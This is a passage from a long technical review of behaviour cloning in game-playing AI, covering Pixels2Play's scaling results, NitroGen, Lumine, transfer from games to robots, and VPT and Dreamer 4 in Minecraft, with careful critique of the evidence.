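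This explains slow progress better than it explains a complete lack of progress. With the usual logarithmic loss, a linear network can't get permanently stuck in training, so small enough steps should eventually lead it to the right policy. Yue and colleagues trained on one example at a time with a fixed step size, and a different procedure might well have succeeded. The experiment is good evidence that depth can speed up learning, but weaker evidence that a network needs depth to avoid copying.

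### A small fall in loss

For the full model, Yue and colleagues varied the amount of data from about 30 million to 500 million frames. They measured the loss as perplexity on key presses. Perplexity is the exponential of the average log loss, so a perfect predictor would score 1. The lowest loss of the 1.2-billion-parameter model closely followed

L(D) = 1.111 + (17/D)^0.2336

where D is the number of training frames. The formula gives 1.146 at 30 million frames and 1.129 at 500 million. Nearly 17 times as much data therefore lowers the perplexity by only about 1.5%. The part above the floor of 1.111 falls by almost half, from 0.035 to 0.018, but halving it again would take about 19 times more data.

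As with the emergencies in NetHack, a fall this small could still matter a lot in play. Most key presses continue from the previous frame, so a model that only copies its last action still predicts most of them correctly. The whole fall could come from raising the probability of the right answer by a third on one prediction in 20. If those were the moments when a player switches from one key to another, the model might play very differently.

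### Swapping the frames

Yue and colleagues tested whether the model was using the screen by changing the frames while keeping the action history the same. They call the result a causality score and calculate it as follows.

1. Take a recorded sequence of frames and actions, and divide it into ten equal chunks.
2. Replace each frame, with probability one half, with a frame from another scene in the same game.
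3. Run the model on the original sequence and on the altered one, with the same recorded actions in both.
4. At the end of each chunk, compare the two sets of predicted probabilities.
5. Add up the differences over all ten chunks and a batch of 32 sequences.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p log(p/q), measures how much the swap changes the model's action probabilities. Here p is the probability of each action before the swap and q is its probability after. If the model gives "forward" a 90% chance before the swap and 50% after, and there is only one other action, the divergence is 0.37. The divergence is zero for a model that looks only at past actions.

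The score generally rose with both model size and the amount of data, except with the smallest dataset of 30 million frames. So larger models trained on more data seem to respond more to the images. But a higher score doesn't mean they respond to the right things. The original brake light was part of the image, so a driving model that relied on it could score highly. So could a game model that works out its last action from the motion between frames and repeats it.

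The score also depends on how confident a model is. Suppose a swap lowers one model's probability of moving forward from 60% to 40%, and another's from 99% to 1%. Both models change their preferred action, but the second model's score is about 55 times as high.

This may partly explain why the score kept rising when models began to overfit. An overfitted model may recognise particular images from its training games and become too confident about what comes next. That would make it more sensitive to a swap without making it a better player. Yue and colleagues recommend considering the score together with the loss.

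The amount of training complicates the comparison between datasets. At some points in training, a 600-million-parameter model trained on 30 million frames scored higher than the same model trained on 500 million. The trend is orderly when each model is compared at its lowest test loss. Larger datasets usually allow longer training before overfitting, so some of the apparent benefit of more data may come from more training steps.

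The full-scale results also cannot confirm the finding about depth from the toy problem, because the 600-million-parameter model has fewer, wider layers than the 300-million-parameter model (9 compared with 20).

### Other evidence on scale

A more direct test is to measure accuracy on the frames where the player's action changes. ByteDance's Seed team did this in *Game-TARS* (2025), which describes a game-playing model trained on more than 20,000 hours of play. Over 90% of the actions in the training sequences repeated the previous one. A version of the model trained with the ordinary loss predicted 59% of held-out actions correctly, but only 12% of those that differed from the action before.

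The team then gave less weight to repeated actions. The first frame of a new action counts in full, the next counts half as much, the next a quarter, and so on, so even a long key press has at most twice the weight of a single frame. Overall accuracy fell to 47%, but accuracy on changed actions rose to 39%. Success in Minecraft combat tasks rose from 14.5% to 22.2%, with smaller gains in the other tasks. A large log may contain many informative moments, but the ordinary loss gives them little weight compared with all the frames where the action stays the same.

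Research on robots gives some support to the case for more data. *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (June 2026) found that more demonstrations substantially reduced the harm from giving a policy a long history, although the number needed depended on the task and the type of network. This benefit from more data is the paper's main point of agreement with Yue and colleagues. *BPP* (2026) cautions that copying is only one of the problems with a long history, because a policy can also learn other irrelevant patterns in past frames. Some networks may even use their past actions too little. *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (2025) trains policies to predict past actions as well as future ones, so that they keep track of how the two are related.

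### How well the models play

Yue and colleagues tested the four models in two simple games they had built and included in the training data. In one, the model drives a hovercraft around a track. The other is a shooting game, where the model's score is the number of hits it lands on the enemy minus the number it takes. Each model played each game 16 times, and the table shows the mean and standard deviation.

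People also watched videos of the models playing DOOM and Quake, without knowing which model was playing, and counted faults such as hitting walls, missing targets and standing idle. The last two columns are totals of the published counts from 18 runs per model.

| Parameters | Lap time, seconds | Shooting score | All faults per 100 seconds | Idling or unnatural movement per 100 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
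| 150 million | 41.1 ± 8.8 | 25.3 ± 6.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 |
| 300 million | 41.7 ± 8.2 | 25.1 ± 5.6 | 6.4 | 2.7 |
| 600 million | 38.1 ± 4.2 | 26.5 ± 10.4 | 5.4 | 1.6 |
| 1.2 billion | 36.8 ± 2.9 | 26.6 ± 3.7 | 4.7 | 1.1 |

The largest model has the best average in every column, but the differences are modest. Its laps were 4.3 seconds faster than the smallest model's, with a standard error of about 2.3 seconds, so chance could explain the gap. The shooting scores are even closer. The clearest change is that the largest model's lap times varied only a third as much. The smaller models sometimes getting stuck repeating an action could explain this, but so could occasional crashes.

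Human evaluators also rated larger models higher and generally preferred their videos. The last column covers unnatural movement, which includes going round in loops and walking backwards, so it is the closest to a count of copying. It doesn't fall steadily with model size, because the 300-million-parameter model did worse than the smallest one. These figures are based on only 10 to 32 faults per model.

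All four models in these tests learned from the full labelled dataset, so the results help show whether a larger model plays better, but not whether more data improves play. The evidence that more data reduces copying comes mainly from the frame-swapping score and from what Yue and colleagues saw during development.

In one further experiment, Yue and colleagues did add data. They used an inverse dynamics model to label about ten times as much public gameplay video, trained a 600-million-parameter model on it, and then trained that model further on the human recordings. Its test loss was substantially lower than the ordinary 600-million-parameter model's. But it took the same 38 seconds to complete a lap, its shooting score was 24 instead of 26.5, and people did not significantly prefer its play. Yue and colleagues suspect that the model learned movements from the extra video that were out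 of place in the games they tested.

The human corrections make it even harder to credit scale alone. They are a tiny share of the data but could total as much as 80 hours, and they are concentrated on moments when an earlier model needed to do something different. Such moments are rare in ordinary play and particularly useful for discouraging copying. Yue and colleagues don't compare their model with one trained without the corrections, so it is unclear how much the corrections contributed.

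The researchers also tested the models in a Quake maze where a door opens only after the player presses three red buttons. The largest model pressed all three in about 20% of runs without instructions and about 80% with the instruction "press the red button". Each condition had only five runs, so this is roughly one success against four, but the instruction helped models of every size.

People often press these buttons while turning around, so a press barely stands out in the recordings, and a clone can match the players closely without pressing them. The instruction gives the model part of the player's reason for acting, which the screen doesn't show. It is a little like the strategy labels in NetHack, except that the model still has it during play. The model may not have learned that the buttons open the door, because it only needs to connect the words with an action to follow the instruction.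 So far it can follow only simple instructions similar to those in its training data, which a commercial vision-language model generated from the recordings.

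## A thousand games: what carries over to games the model has not seen

Yue and colleagues tested Pixels2Play on games from its own training data, so its scores could reflect habits that work only in those games. A harder test is to put a model in a game it has never seen. Knowing which keys people press in another game should be of little use there, but any more general skills it has learned, such as turning the camera towards a target or backing away from an attack, should partly carry over.

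Learning general skills probably requires recordings of many games. Videos of play are plentiful, but most don't show which buttons the player pressed. *NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026) used videos that show the button presses.

### Reading the controller from the screen

Some players who post videos run software called an input overlay. It draws a small gamepad in a corner of the screen and lights up each button as the player presses it. Researchers from NVIDIA and several universities collected 71,000 hours of these videos from 818 people.

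To recover the button presses, a program first compares 25 frames from each video with about 300 pictures of controllers and crops the area that matches best. A neural network then looks at pairs of consecutive frames and detects the position of each joystick and which buttons are down. The researchers trained this network on 8 million artificial examples, made by drawing controllers in known positions over game footage. Reading the button presses from the picture is easier than inferring them from what happens in the game, as an inverse dynamics model must.

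To check the labels, Magne and colleagues recorded play in six games along with the true inputs. The network read the buttons correctly 96% of the time, ranging from 91% to 98% across types of controller. That figure probably overstates how well the network detects presses, since most buttons are unpressed most of the time. For joystick positions, the average R² was 0.84, where 1 is a perfect reading and 0 is no better than always guessing the average position. It ranged from 0.77 for PlayStation 5 controllers to 0.92 for Xbox One controllers.

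A model trained on all the footage did nothing too often, so the researchers kept only stretches in which the player was pressing a button or moving a stick at least half the time, which left 40,000 hours. They also masked the on-screen drawing of the gamepad, because the model could otherwise have read the player's action from it, like the driving network that brakes in response to the brake light.

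The dataset includes more than 1,000 games but covers them very unevenly. Fifteen games have more than 1,000 hours of video each and together account for over a third of the total, while 685 games have less than ten hours each. Action role-playing games, in which the player fights in real time and develops a character, make up 35% of the hours.

### Training and testing NitroGen

NitroGen has 500 million parameters and bases its actions on a single frame. Magne and colleagues found no benefit from adding earlier frames. The model also isn't given its past actions, so it can't copy them directly. It produces the next 16 actions together because this made its movements more consistent than producing one at a time.

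The training is behaviour cloning with a loss suited to joysticks, whose positions vary continuously. The researchers take the player's next 16 actions, a, and mix them with random noise ε:

xₜ = (1 − t) · ε + t · a

Here t is the share of the true actions in the mixture, from 0 to 1, not time in the game. The network receives the frame, t and xₜ, and learns to predict a − ε, the direction from the noise to the actions. In play, it starts from pure noise and takes 16 small steps in the directions it predicts. This method can represent a choice between several good moves. If half the players dodge left and half dodge right, NitroGen can produce either dodge, whereas a network trained to give one best estimate of the joystick position would average the two and not dodge at all.

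For testing, the researchers wrote software that freezes a commercial game's clock while the model computes its next actions. Their benchmark has 30 tasks in ten games. Eleven tasks involve combat, ten involve navigation, and nine depend on the mechanics of a particular game. An attempt usually lasts a few minutes, and people judge the result.

The model's average completion rates were 45% to 61% for combat, 38% to 55% for navigation and 54% to 62% for the game-specific tasks. Each range covers the averages for 3D games, 2D games seen from above and 2D games seen from the side.

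These ten games seem to have been in the training data, since the researchers had to remove a game before they could test transfer to it. They report that the model did about as well in levels generated afresh each time as in fixed levels it might have memorised. This is some evidence against memorisation, but each game's score comes from only 15 attempts. If the true success rate is around 50%, the standard error is 13 percentage points, so the test could easily miss a moderate difference.

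### Fine-tuning on a game left out of training

In January 2026, Magne and colleagues wrote in their abstract that NitroGen "transfers effectively to unseen games". In the version published in June at CVPR, a computer vision conference, they added the important qualification "When fine-tuned". Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, more specific dataset. The researchers pre-trained NitroGen on every game except one, then fine-tuned it on recordings of the game they had left out. For comparison, they trained an identical network from scratch on the same recordings, with the same amount of computing.

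They did this with a 3D action role-playing game and a roguelike, a type of game that generates new levels for each attempt. The percentages below are average task completion rates.

| Game left out | Tasks | Hours of that game | From scratch | Fine-tuned | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roguelike | All | 60 | 48.1% | 53.0% | 10% |
| Roguelike | All | 120 | 57.8% | 65.6% | 13% |
| Roguelike | All | 240 | 76.0% | 81.0% | 7% |
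| Action role-playing | Combat | 30 | 48.3% | 73.3% | 52% |
| Action role-playing | Navigation | 30 | 48.0% | 60.0% | 25% |
| Action role-playing | Game-specific | 30 | 63.3% | 66.6% | 5% |

The 52% gain is thus for one kind of task in one game, and amounts to 25 percentage points. Relative gains can also look large when the baseline is low. For example, a rise from 2% to 3% is a 50% gain.

With 60 hours of roguelike recordings, pre-training on tens of thousands of hours of other games helped roughly as much as 25 more hours of the roguelike would have. Without pre-training, doubling the recordings from 60 to 120 hours raised the completion rate by 9.7 points. If equal percentage increases in recordings add equal numbers of points, a network trained from scratch would need about 85 hours to match the fine-tuned model's score at 60. At 120 hours, the same calculation gives about 40 extra hours.

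If a model succeeds in a new game with no new data, it must already have had the necessary skills. A gain after fine-tuning shows only that pre-training helped the model use the new recordings, which contain the controls, the enemies and often the solutions to the tasks. Pre-training might have helped by teaching the network to pick out characters and walls in game graphics. Magne and colleagues report no score for NitroGen in a game left out of pre-training before fine-tuning on it. Another useful control would be to pre-train on the same videos with the actions swapped between them. If most of the gain remained, it would have come from learning to interpret the images rather than from learning which actions to take.

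The differences between tasks suggest that the model reused some knowledge of how to act. The gain was much larger in combat than in tasks built on mechanics specific to one game, whereas better vision should help with most tasks. Action role-playing games, the most common type in the dataset, tend to share conventions such as using the left stick to move and a button to dodge. A clone can reuse those conventions without having learned how an unfamiliar game responds to its actions.

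### From Genshin Impact to three other games

In *Lumine*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance tested a model in new games without fine-tuning. They had trained it on only one game, Genshin Impact, where players explore a large open world, fight monsters and follow a story. Contractors started new accounts and played through the first region. After filtering, this produced 1,731 hours of screen recordings with keyboard and mouse actions.

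Lumine also differs from NitroGen in that it started as a vision-language model, a network already trained on images and text from the web. It has 7 billion parameters, processes the screen five times a second, and outputs key presses and mouse movements as text. After the gameplay recordings, it trained on 200 hours of play with written instructions and 15 hours in which annotators had written down the player's likely thoughts. The final model can generate such thoughts as text before acting.

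To see what the model learned from the recordings alone, people watched videos of it at different points in pre-training and scored six abilities from 1 (no relevant behaviour) to 5 (immediate and accurate). The model could pick up objects and talk to characters after fewer than 100 hours of data. It became reliable at basic combat and using menus at around 1,000 hours. Navigation and game mechanics, such as lighting a torch with a fire character, needed roughly the whole dataset, and the model still often failed to complete the game mechanics.

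A five-point scale can make gradual improvement look sudden, so I would treat these thresholds as approximate, but their order is informative. Tan and colleagues attribute the trouble with puzzles to how rarely each kind appears in ordinary play. A player picks up hundreds of objects for every unusual mechanism they encounter. They also trained a smaller model with 2 billion parameters. After about 1,200 hours of data, its success on game tasks started to decline even though its loss kept falling. The NetHack transformer similarly played worse as its predictions improved.

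The researchers then ran the final model in three other games, with no further training and the same prompt.

| Game | Similarity to Genshin Impact | Lumine | New human players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wuthering Waves | Open world, real-time combat, similar controls | First two missions in 107 minutes | 101 minutes |
| Honkai: Star Rail | Similar menus, turn-based combat, no jumping | First chapter in 7 hours | 4.7 hours |
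| Black Myth: Wukong | Realistic graphics, harder combat, invisible walls | Could not complete longer tasks | Not reported |

The human times are estimates from five experienced players who had not played these games before. Still, finishing the first missions of an unfamiliar game at close to human speed is much stronger evidence of transfer than NitroGen's relative gains. Wuthering Waves also came out after the underlying vision-language model's knowledge cutoff, so the model is unlikely to have been trained on guides to it. Tan and colleagues don't make this argument for the other two games.

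Lumine's mistakes show what it carried over. In Wuthering Waves, it called the hero "Traveler", the hero's name in Genshin Impact. In Honkai: Star Rail, it tried to jump gaps, although the game has no jump, and often returned to the same gap after failing. It got through many fights partly because the game shares some keys with Genshin Impact. It never learned that a skill needs a target or that a special attack must be confirmed with the space bar, but it sometimes pressed the right key by chance. It beat the final boss only after lowering the difficulty. In Black Myth: Wukong, the health bar and other indicators disappear while the player explores, and Lumine then treated the game as a cutscene and waited for it to end.

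So the model applied habits it had learned in Genshin Impact wherever the screen looked similar enough. How well this worked depended on whether the new game responded in the same way. Some of its success may also come from reading, since these games tell new players which key to press and a vision-language model can read the instruction. The researchers didn't run the underlying model in the new games without the Genshin Impact training, so the results don't show how much the recordings contributed. The results also don't show that behaviour cloning alone would have been enough, because the model that played had also learned to follow instructions and write down its reasoning.

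### From games to robots

If skills can transfer between games, they might also transfer from games to robots and other machines. General Intuition, a company that grew out of the clip-sharing service Medal, is building on this idea. In October 2025 TechCrunch reported that Medal's users upload around two billion videos a year, from tens of thousands of games. General Intuition told TechCrunch that its model could predict the right actions in environments it had not trained on, using only what appears on the screen. It also said the approach should transfer naturally to robot arms, drones and vehicles, because people often steer these with game controllers.

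Those were statements to a journalist, with no success rate or baseline to judge them by. General Intuition's Rocket League simulator comes with detailed measurements, but it learned from a bot's matches instead of Medal clips, so its results can't support the claim. The argument about controllers is also incomplete, because a game and a drone can share a controller and still respond differently to the same input. A game character may stop as soon as the player releases the stick, while a drone keeps drifting.

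In *D2E*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2025) measured transfer to robots directly. They trained a vision-language model with a billion parameters on 259 hours of people playing games on desktop computers. A second version also learned from more than 1,000 hours of YouTube videos, with actions labelled by an inverse dynamics model. They then trained both versions on robot demonstrations and compared them with the original model trained only on the demonstrations. The table gives success rates.

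| Robot test | No game training | Human recordings | Human recordings and YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, simulated arm | 84.8% | 96.6% | 92.2% |
| LIBERO, long tasks only | 54.2% | 93.6% | 87.2% |
| Meta-World, simulated arm | 19.9% | 25.0% | 24.8% |
| Moving a cube with a real arm | 70% | 80% | 80% |
| CANVAS, simulated navigation | 75.3% | 75.3% | 83.3% |

Choi and colleagues highlight scores of 96.6% and 83.3%, but different versions of the model achieved them. Training on the YouTube videos improved navigation but worsened the robot arm's performance on LIBERO. The researchers suggest that handling objects needs precise human data, while navigation benefits more from variety.

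Only one of these tests used a physical robot. Each model made 30 attempts in that test, so the difference between 70% and 80% is three successes, which could easily be chance. The gain on LIBERO is much larger, and about five-sixths of it comes from the long tasks, where the original model did badly. But the game-trained models started with far more practice at producing actions of any kind. Choi and colleagues found that these models improved on the robot data from the start, whereas the original model's loss stayed flat at first. They take this as evidence that game training gives the model better representations for control. It might also mean that the original model first had to learn to output actions instead of sentences.

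A later experiment started from a model already designed to control robots, which makes that explanation less likely. In *Game-Enhanced Embodied Learning with Event and Foresight Pretraining*, Shan, Jin and colleagues (2026) used 223 hours of Choi and colleagues' recordings to train the model to predict features of the coming video frames and the player's inputs over the next second. They then trained it on LIBERO's robot demonstrations, and it succeeded in 90.55% of 2,000 attempts, compared with 85.90% for the same model without the game training.

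Results on individual tasks varied widely around the average. The game-trained model did better on 24 of the 40 tasks, worse on ten and the same on six. Successes in 50 attempts rose from 14 to 30 for placing two mugs on their plates, but fell from 42 to 24 for putting soup and tomato sauce in a basket. Shan and colleagues trained each version once, so some of these changes may come from chance differences between training runs. They point out that the game-trained model had more training overall, and that their experiment can't separate the effect of the extra training from the effect of the games.

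The two studies used overlapping recordings and the same benchmark, but found larger gains on different kinds of task. Choi and colleagues' model gained 39 points on long tasks and 1.4 on tasks that test spatial relations, while Shan and colleagues' model gained 2.4 on long tasks and 9.2 on spatial ones. If games taught one particular skill that robots need, we would expect the two models' gains to be more alike. Choi and colleagues' model improved most where it had been weakest, as it might have after extra training of any kind. Shan and colleagues' model was also weakest on long tasks, at 79.8%, but improved little there. Comparing these results with results from equal amounts of training on ordinary video, or on more robot data, would help show how much of either gain came from the games.

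Neither study tested a model on a robot without giving it robot demonstrations. Keyboard presses don't specify how to move a robot arm's joints, so these designs need some robot data. The evidence supports game recordings as useful preparation for robot training, at least in simulation, but not as a replacement for it.

### Seconds, minutes and hours

Long tasks are still a problem for Lumine. Its longest missions took hours, but Genshin Impact puts a golden marker on the screen to show players where to go next, so Lumine didn't have to do much of the planning. Its memory holds only about four seconds of play and the last piece of reasoning it wrote. When a wall blocked the direct route to a marker, it often started on the detour, then walked back to the wall because the reason for the detour was no longer in its memory. When several markers appeared together, it went back and forth between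 them. In a region it had not trained on, it accidentally switched the marker off and wandered for about two hours before turning it back on.

In *GameHorizon Suite*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how a task's difficulty changes with its length. They recorded 5,000 hours of play by 100 experienced players across 21 games. A vision-language model then described the play at three levels: operations lasting 1 to 5 seconds, goals lasting 1 to 2 minutes, and strategies lasting 5 to 8 minutes. From these descriptions they made 5,000 multiple-choice questions. Some ask which actions carry out a short instruction, and others ask which sequence of operations would achieve a longer goal.

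Across 47 models, planning future actions and breaking goals into steps were harder than choosing the current action. Adding descriptions of the player's longer-term goals to the frames raised accuracy at planning future actions by 7.2 percentage points. Instructions similarly helped Pixels2Play in the Quake maze.

These results give little evidence of how well cloned policies plan. NitroGen and Pixels2Play can't answer questions, so Wang and colleagues tested them only on choosing actions, by checking which of the four options best matched the actions each model produced. Magne and colleagues themselves describe NitroGen as unable to plan over long periods. The answers counted as correct on questions about goals also depend on another model's account of what the player was doing, which may sometimes be wrong.

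To check the questions against real play, Wang and colleagues had 12 of the models attempt 20 longer tasks in Minecraft, each with two to six short steps. Models that answered more questions correctly tended to play better. But Gemini 3.6 Flash sometimes identified the right operations and then put an object in the wrong place or followed the wrong recipe for a cake. A task counts as complete only if every step succeeds, so a model that gets each step right 90% of the time would finish a six-step task only 53% of the time.

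## Minecraft: copying the players and learning how the world responds

Minecraft allows a direct comparison of the two training objectives, because researchers have used the same recordings of people playing it both to clone players and to build a world model. Players start with nothing in a randomly generated world of blocks, which they can break, collect and combine into tools. The game sets no particular goal, but each tool lets players collect new materials. They turn logs into planks, then use planks to make sticks and a crafting table, which they need to make a wooden pickaxe. With the wooden pickaxe they can mine stone for a stone pickaxe, and with that they can mine iron ore. A furnace turns the ore into iron for an iron pickaxe, which can mine diamonds.

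Experienced players take about 20 minutes to find a diamond, which is 24,000 actions at 20 per second. Learning this by trial and error is very hard. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022), Baker, Akkaya and colleagues at OpenAI point out that getting a single log means holding down the attack button for 60 steps in a row. A network that pressed it at random half the time would manage this about once in 2⁶⁰ (roughly a billion billion) attempts.

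### Labelling online video

Most online Minecraft video doesn't show the player's inputs, so Baker and colleagues paid people $20 an hour to play normally while software recorded their screens and inputs. They used 1,962 hours of these recordings to train an inverse dynamics model, which infers a player's inputs from video. On held-out recordings from the paid players, the model got 90.6% of key presses right, and its R² for mouse movement was 0.97. The team also found about 270,000 hours of video online and removed footage from other game modes or with logos or faces on the screen. They then used the model to label the remaining 70,000 hours with the players' likely inputs.

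Inferring a past action is easier than choosing the next one because the model can see what happened afterwards. If o′ is the next frame, then by Bayes' rule

p(a | h, o′) ∝ p(a | h) · p(o′ | h, a)

The first factor on the right-hand side is the player's habits, and the second is the dynamics. Suppose a player at a fork is equally likely to turn left or right. A clone can predict the turn correctly only half the time. But if the next frame is 99 times as likely after a left turn as after a right turn, the inverse dynamics model can assign a 99% probability to left. It has to rely on habits only when an action has no visible effect, such as pressing the jump key in mid-air.

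Baker and colleagues found that the inverse dynamics model needed only about a hundredth as much data as a clone trained on the same recordings. To test how many labelled hours were enough, they trained inverse dynamics models on different amounts of data, used each to label the same videos of early play, and trained a clone on each set of labelled videos. The clones crafted nothing when the labels came from a model trained on less than 10 hours, and they made crafting tables only with 50 hours or more. There was little or no gain beyond 100 hours, which would have cost about $2,000.

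This knowledge of the game is limited, though. The model can recognise that a player has hit a block without being able to predict what the block will drop.

### What the clone could do

Baker and colleagues trained a 500-million-parameter network to imitate the players in the 70,000 hours of labelled video. They then let it play for an hour at a time, with no training on any particular task. It chopped down trees, made planks, swam, hunted animals for food and took items from chests in villages. It also learned to climb by jumping and quickly placing a block under its feet. But it averaged only 0.19 crafting tables an hour, compared with 5.44 for the paid players, and it never made a wooden tool.

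These skills depended on the amount of data. Clones made crafting tables only when they were trained on more than 5,000 hours of video. The researchers then trained each clone further on recordings of people building a basic house. After this, only the clone that had started with all 70,000 hours learned to make stone tools. That clone was also seven times larger than the others, so its size may be part of the reason.

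After further training on about 420 hours of house recordings, the main clone made 213 times as many crafting tables and began to make wooden and stone tools. Training it instead on 3,000 hours of online video of early play raised the number of crafting tables only 2.5 times and produced no new skills. In the house recordings, players often spent their first two minutes making tools, so the skills the clone lacked came up repeatedly.

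Loss again did not track how well the model played. The clone's loss on the paid players' recordings, which it had not trained on, began to rise after seven of its 30 passes through the online video. Yet the clone did not play worse, and it kept improving as a starting point for further training. In NetHack and Genshin Impact, play got worse while loss kept falling.

Baker and colleagues then used reinforcement learning in the real game, rewarding each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. This took about 194,000 hours of game time. A network that started with random weights earned almost no reward. One that started from the general clone learned to mine iron ore and make furnaces, but not to smelt the iron. One that started from the clone trained further on early play did much better:

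| Item | Agent | Paid players given the same goal |
|---|---|---|
| Iron pickaxe | over 80% | 57% |
| Diamond | almost 20% | 15% |
| Diamond pickaxe | 2.5% | 12% |

Baker and colleagues suspect that the general clone tried smelting too rarely, even when it had the materials. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) explains the early-game clone's advantage differently. The reward could subtly mislead an agent, but the early-game clone was less likely to go wrong because it had learned the basic steps from players who did them correctly.

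During reinforcement learning, the researchers also penalised the agent for departing from the clone's behaviour. Without this penalty, the agent never got past making crafting tables, probably because it lost the later skills while practising the earlier ones. The clone may therefore have learned skills that it didn't use in its own games.

### Must a capable clone have a world model?

The clone can chop down a tree, although it was never trained to predict what happens to the tree. It could still have learned to predict this indirectly. The theorem of Richens and colleagues implies that a sufficiently competent agent must have done so, because one could work out from its choices between goals how the environment responds to its actions.

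For example, a block of gravel in Minecraft has a 10% chance of dropping flint. One could estimate this number from an agent's behaviour by asking it to break 100 blocks of gravel and letting it choose between two goals, getting flint at most k times or getting it more than k times. The agent's first action shows which goal it chose. A good agent will choose "more than k" when k is small and "at most k" when k is large, switching at around k = 10. Dividing the value of k at the switch by 100 gives an estimate of 0.1. A less competent agent may choose wrongly when the two goals are about equally hard, so the estimate has some error.

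Like other ordinary clones, Baker and colleagues' network takes no goal as input, so nobody can offer it this choice. The researchers tried steering a version of it with captions from the videos, but the captions had only a weak effect.

The clone also isn't competent enough. The theorem's error bound grows without limit as δ, the agent's allowed shortfall relative to the best possible success rate, approaches 1. The clone never made a wooden pickaxe, so δ is 1 for any goal that requires one. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* extends the theorem to agents that, like this clone, act partly at random, but it requires δ to be below one half. The agent must therefore succeed more than half as often as the best possible agent.

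The original theorem also assumes that the agent can see the full state of its environment. According to *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024), the clone sees only the last 128 frames, or 6.4 seconds. It can't see inside a hill or remember a cave it left a minute ago. The theorem's extension allows for hidden information, but its goals refer to the true state of the world, including things the agent may never be able to check. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, the agent can be optimal without knowing the hidden dynamics.

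Finally, both versions assume that every state can be reached from every other. This isn't true in Minecraft, where a player who has turned diamonds into a pickaxe can't put the ore back in the ground.

The clone may still have a world model, because the theorem's conditions are sufficient but may not be necessary. Richens and colleagues also tested an agent in a small random environment with 20 states and five actions. It failed completely at some goals, but its choices still revealed the environment's dynamics with a low average error. But the agent had learned from random actions, which cover that environment much more evenly than people's choices cover Minecraft.

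### Practising inside a learned world model

A more direct approach is to train a network to predict how the game responds. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) introduced Dreamer 3, which learned a world model while playing and found diamonds without any human data. It needed about 1,400 hours in a version of the game with simplified crafting. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) then introduced Dreamer 4, which learns only from recordings, without playing the real game during training. It uses 2,541 hours of the paid players' recordings, with a tenth kept for testing.

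Dreamer 4 first learns to compress each frame into a smaller set of numbers. It then learns to predict the next compressed frame from the earlier frames and the player's actions. In training, the researchers mix the true compressed frame with random noise, and the network learns to recover the original. Magne and colleagues trained NitroGen in much the same way, but added the noise to the player's actions. To generate a new frame, Dreamer 4 starts from pure noise and removes it in four steps. It can generate 21 frames a second on a single graphics processor, slightly faster than the game runs, and can use the previous 9.6 seconds of play.

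The next stage adds a policy. The researchers used events logged in the recordings, such as mining iron ore, to define 20 tasks. Given a task, the network learns to predict the player's next actions and whether the task is complete.

Hafner and colleagues took two precautions to keep the players' habits and successes from distorting the predicted dynamics. They did not let the model use the task as an input when predicting frames. Otherwise, when the task was to mine diamonds, the model might predict a diamond simply because players doing that task often found one, much like the network in Ortega and colleagues' example that predicts a prize in whichever box it opens. They also trained the dynamics on clips drawn evenly from all the recordings, while training the policy on clips in which players completed a task. A model trained only on successes would predict that its actions succeed more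 often than they do.

The policy then practises. Starting from a moment in a recording, it chooses an action, the world model generates the next frame, and the network predicts whether the task is complete. This repeats to produce an imagined stretch of play. The network also learns to estimate the value vₜ, the total future reward it expects at step t, with later rewards counting for less. Training compares this with the return

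Rₜ = rₜ + γ · ((1 − λ) · vₜ + λ · Rₜ₊₁)

Here rₜ is the predicted reward, and λ sets how much the return depends on the rest of the imagined play rather than on the value estimate. The discount γ is 0.997, so a reward 230 steps (about 12 seconds) away counts half as much as an immediate one. Training makes the chosen action more likely if Rₜ is at least vₜ, and less likely otherwise. As in Baker and colleagues' method, a penalty keeps the policy close to the clone. The world model stays fixed during practice.

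### How far Dreamer 4 gets

Hafner and colleagues tested several agents in 1,000 hour-long games of real Minecraft. The table shows how often each agent obtained each item. The first column is Baker and colleagues' clone, trained further on online videos of early play. The next three are clones trained on the paid players' recordings. One started from scratch, one from Google's vision-language model Gemma 3, and one from Dreamer 4's world model.

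| Item | VPT clone | Clone from scratch | Clone from Gemma 3 | Clone from world model | Dreamer 4 after practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 84.3% | 97.3% | 98.5% | 99.6% | 99.1% |
| Planks | 65.3% | 95.7% | 98.3% | 99.6% | 98.9% |
| Crafting table | 4.7% | 93.5% | 97.2% | 99.1% | 98.5% |
| Stick | 52.6% | 95.0% | 97.7% | 98.9% | 98.7% |
| Wooden pickaxe | 0.0% | 86.5% | 94.1% | 97.3% | 96.6% |
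| Cobblestone | 6.9% | 83.9% | 91.6% | 97.2% | 95.9% |
| Stone pickaxe | 0.0% | 53.8% | 76.7% | 89.4% | 90.1% |
| Iron ore | 0.1% | 26.5% | 46.3% | 62.9% | 66.7% |
| Furnace | 0.0% | 16.2% | 42.4% | 51.1% | 58.1% |
| Iron ingot | 0.1% | 4.3% | 22.5% | 27.8% | 39.5% |
| Iron pickaxe | 0.0% | 0.6% | 11.2% | 16.9% | 29.0% |
| Diamond | none | none | none | none | 0.7% |

Dreamer 4 found diamonds in seven games, while none of the clones found any. If the clone built on the world model had the same true success rate, it would have about a one in 1,000 chance of finding none in 1,000 games.

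The comparison with the VPT clone is weak evidence about the value of a world model. Hafner and colleagues didn't test the version trained on house-building, which could make stone tools. The VPT clone also received much smaller images and no task, and it learned from inferred actions instead of recorded ones. Even a clone trained from scratch on the paid players' recordings, without tasks, made a wooden pickaxe in 34% of games. Dreamer 4 used about 28 times less data than the VPT clone, counting the 70,000 hours of video left after filtering. Hafner and colleagues say 100 times less because they count all 270,000 hours that Baker and colleagues found.

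The comparisons among agents trained on the paid players' recordings are more useful. A clone trained from scratch had a 0.6% success rate with iron pickaxes. Starting from the world model raised this to 16.9%, and practice raised it to 29.0%. Dreamer 4 therefore had much of its advantage over ordinary cloning before it practised. Learning to predict the game seems to produce features that help in choosing actions, although the world model had also trained on recordings that were not in the first clone's training data.

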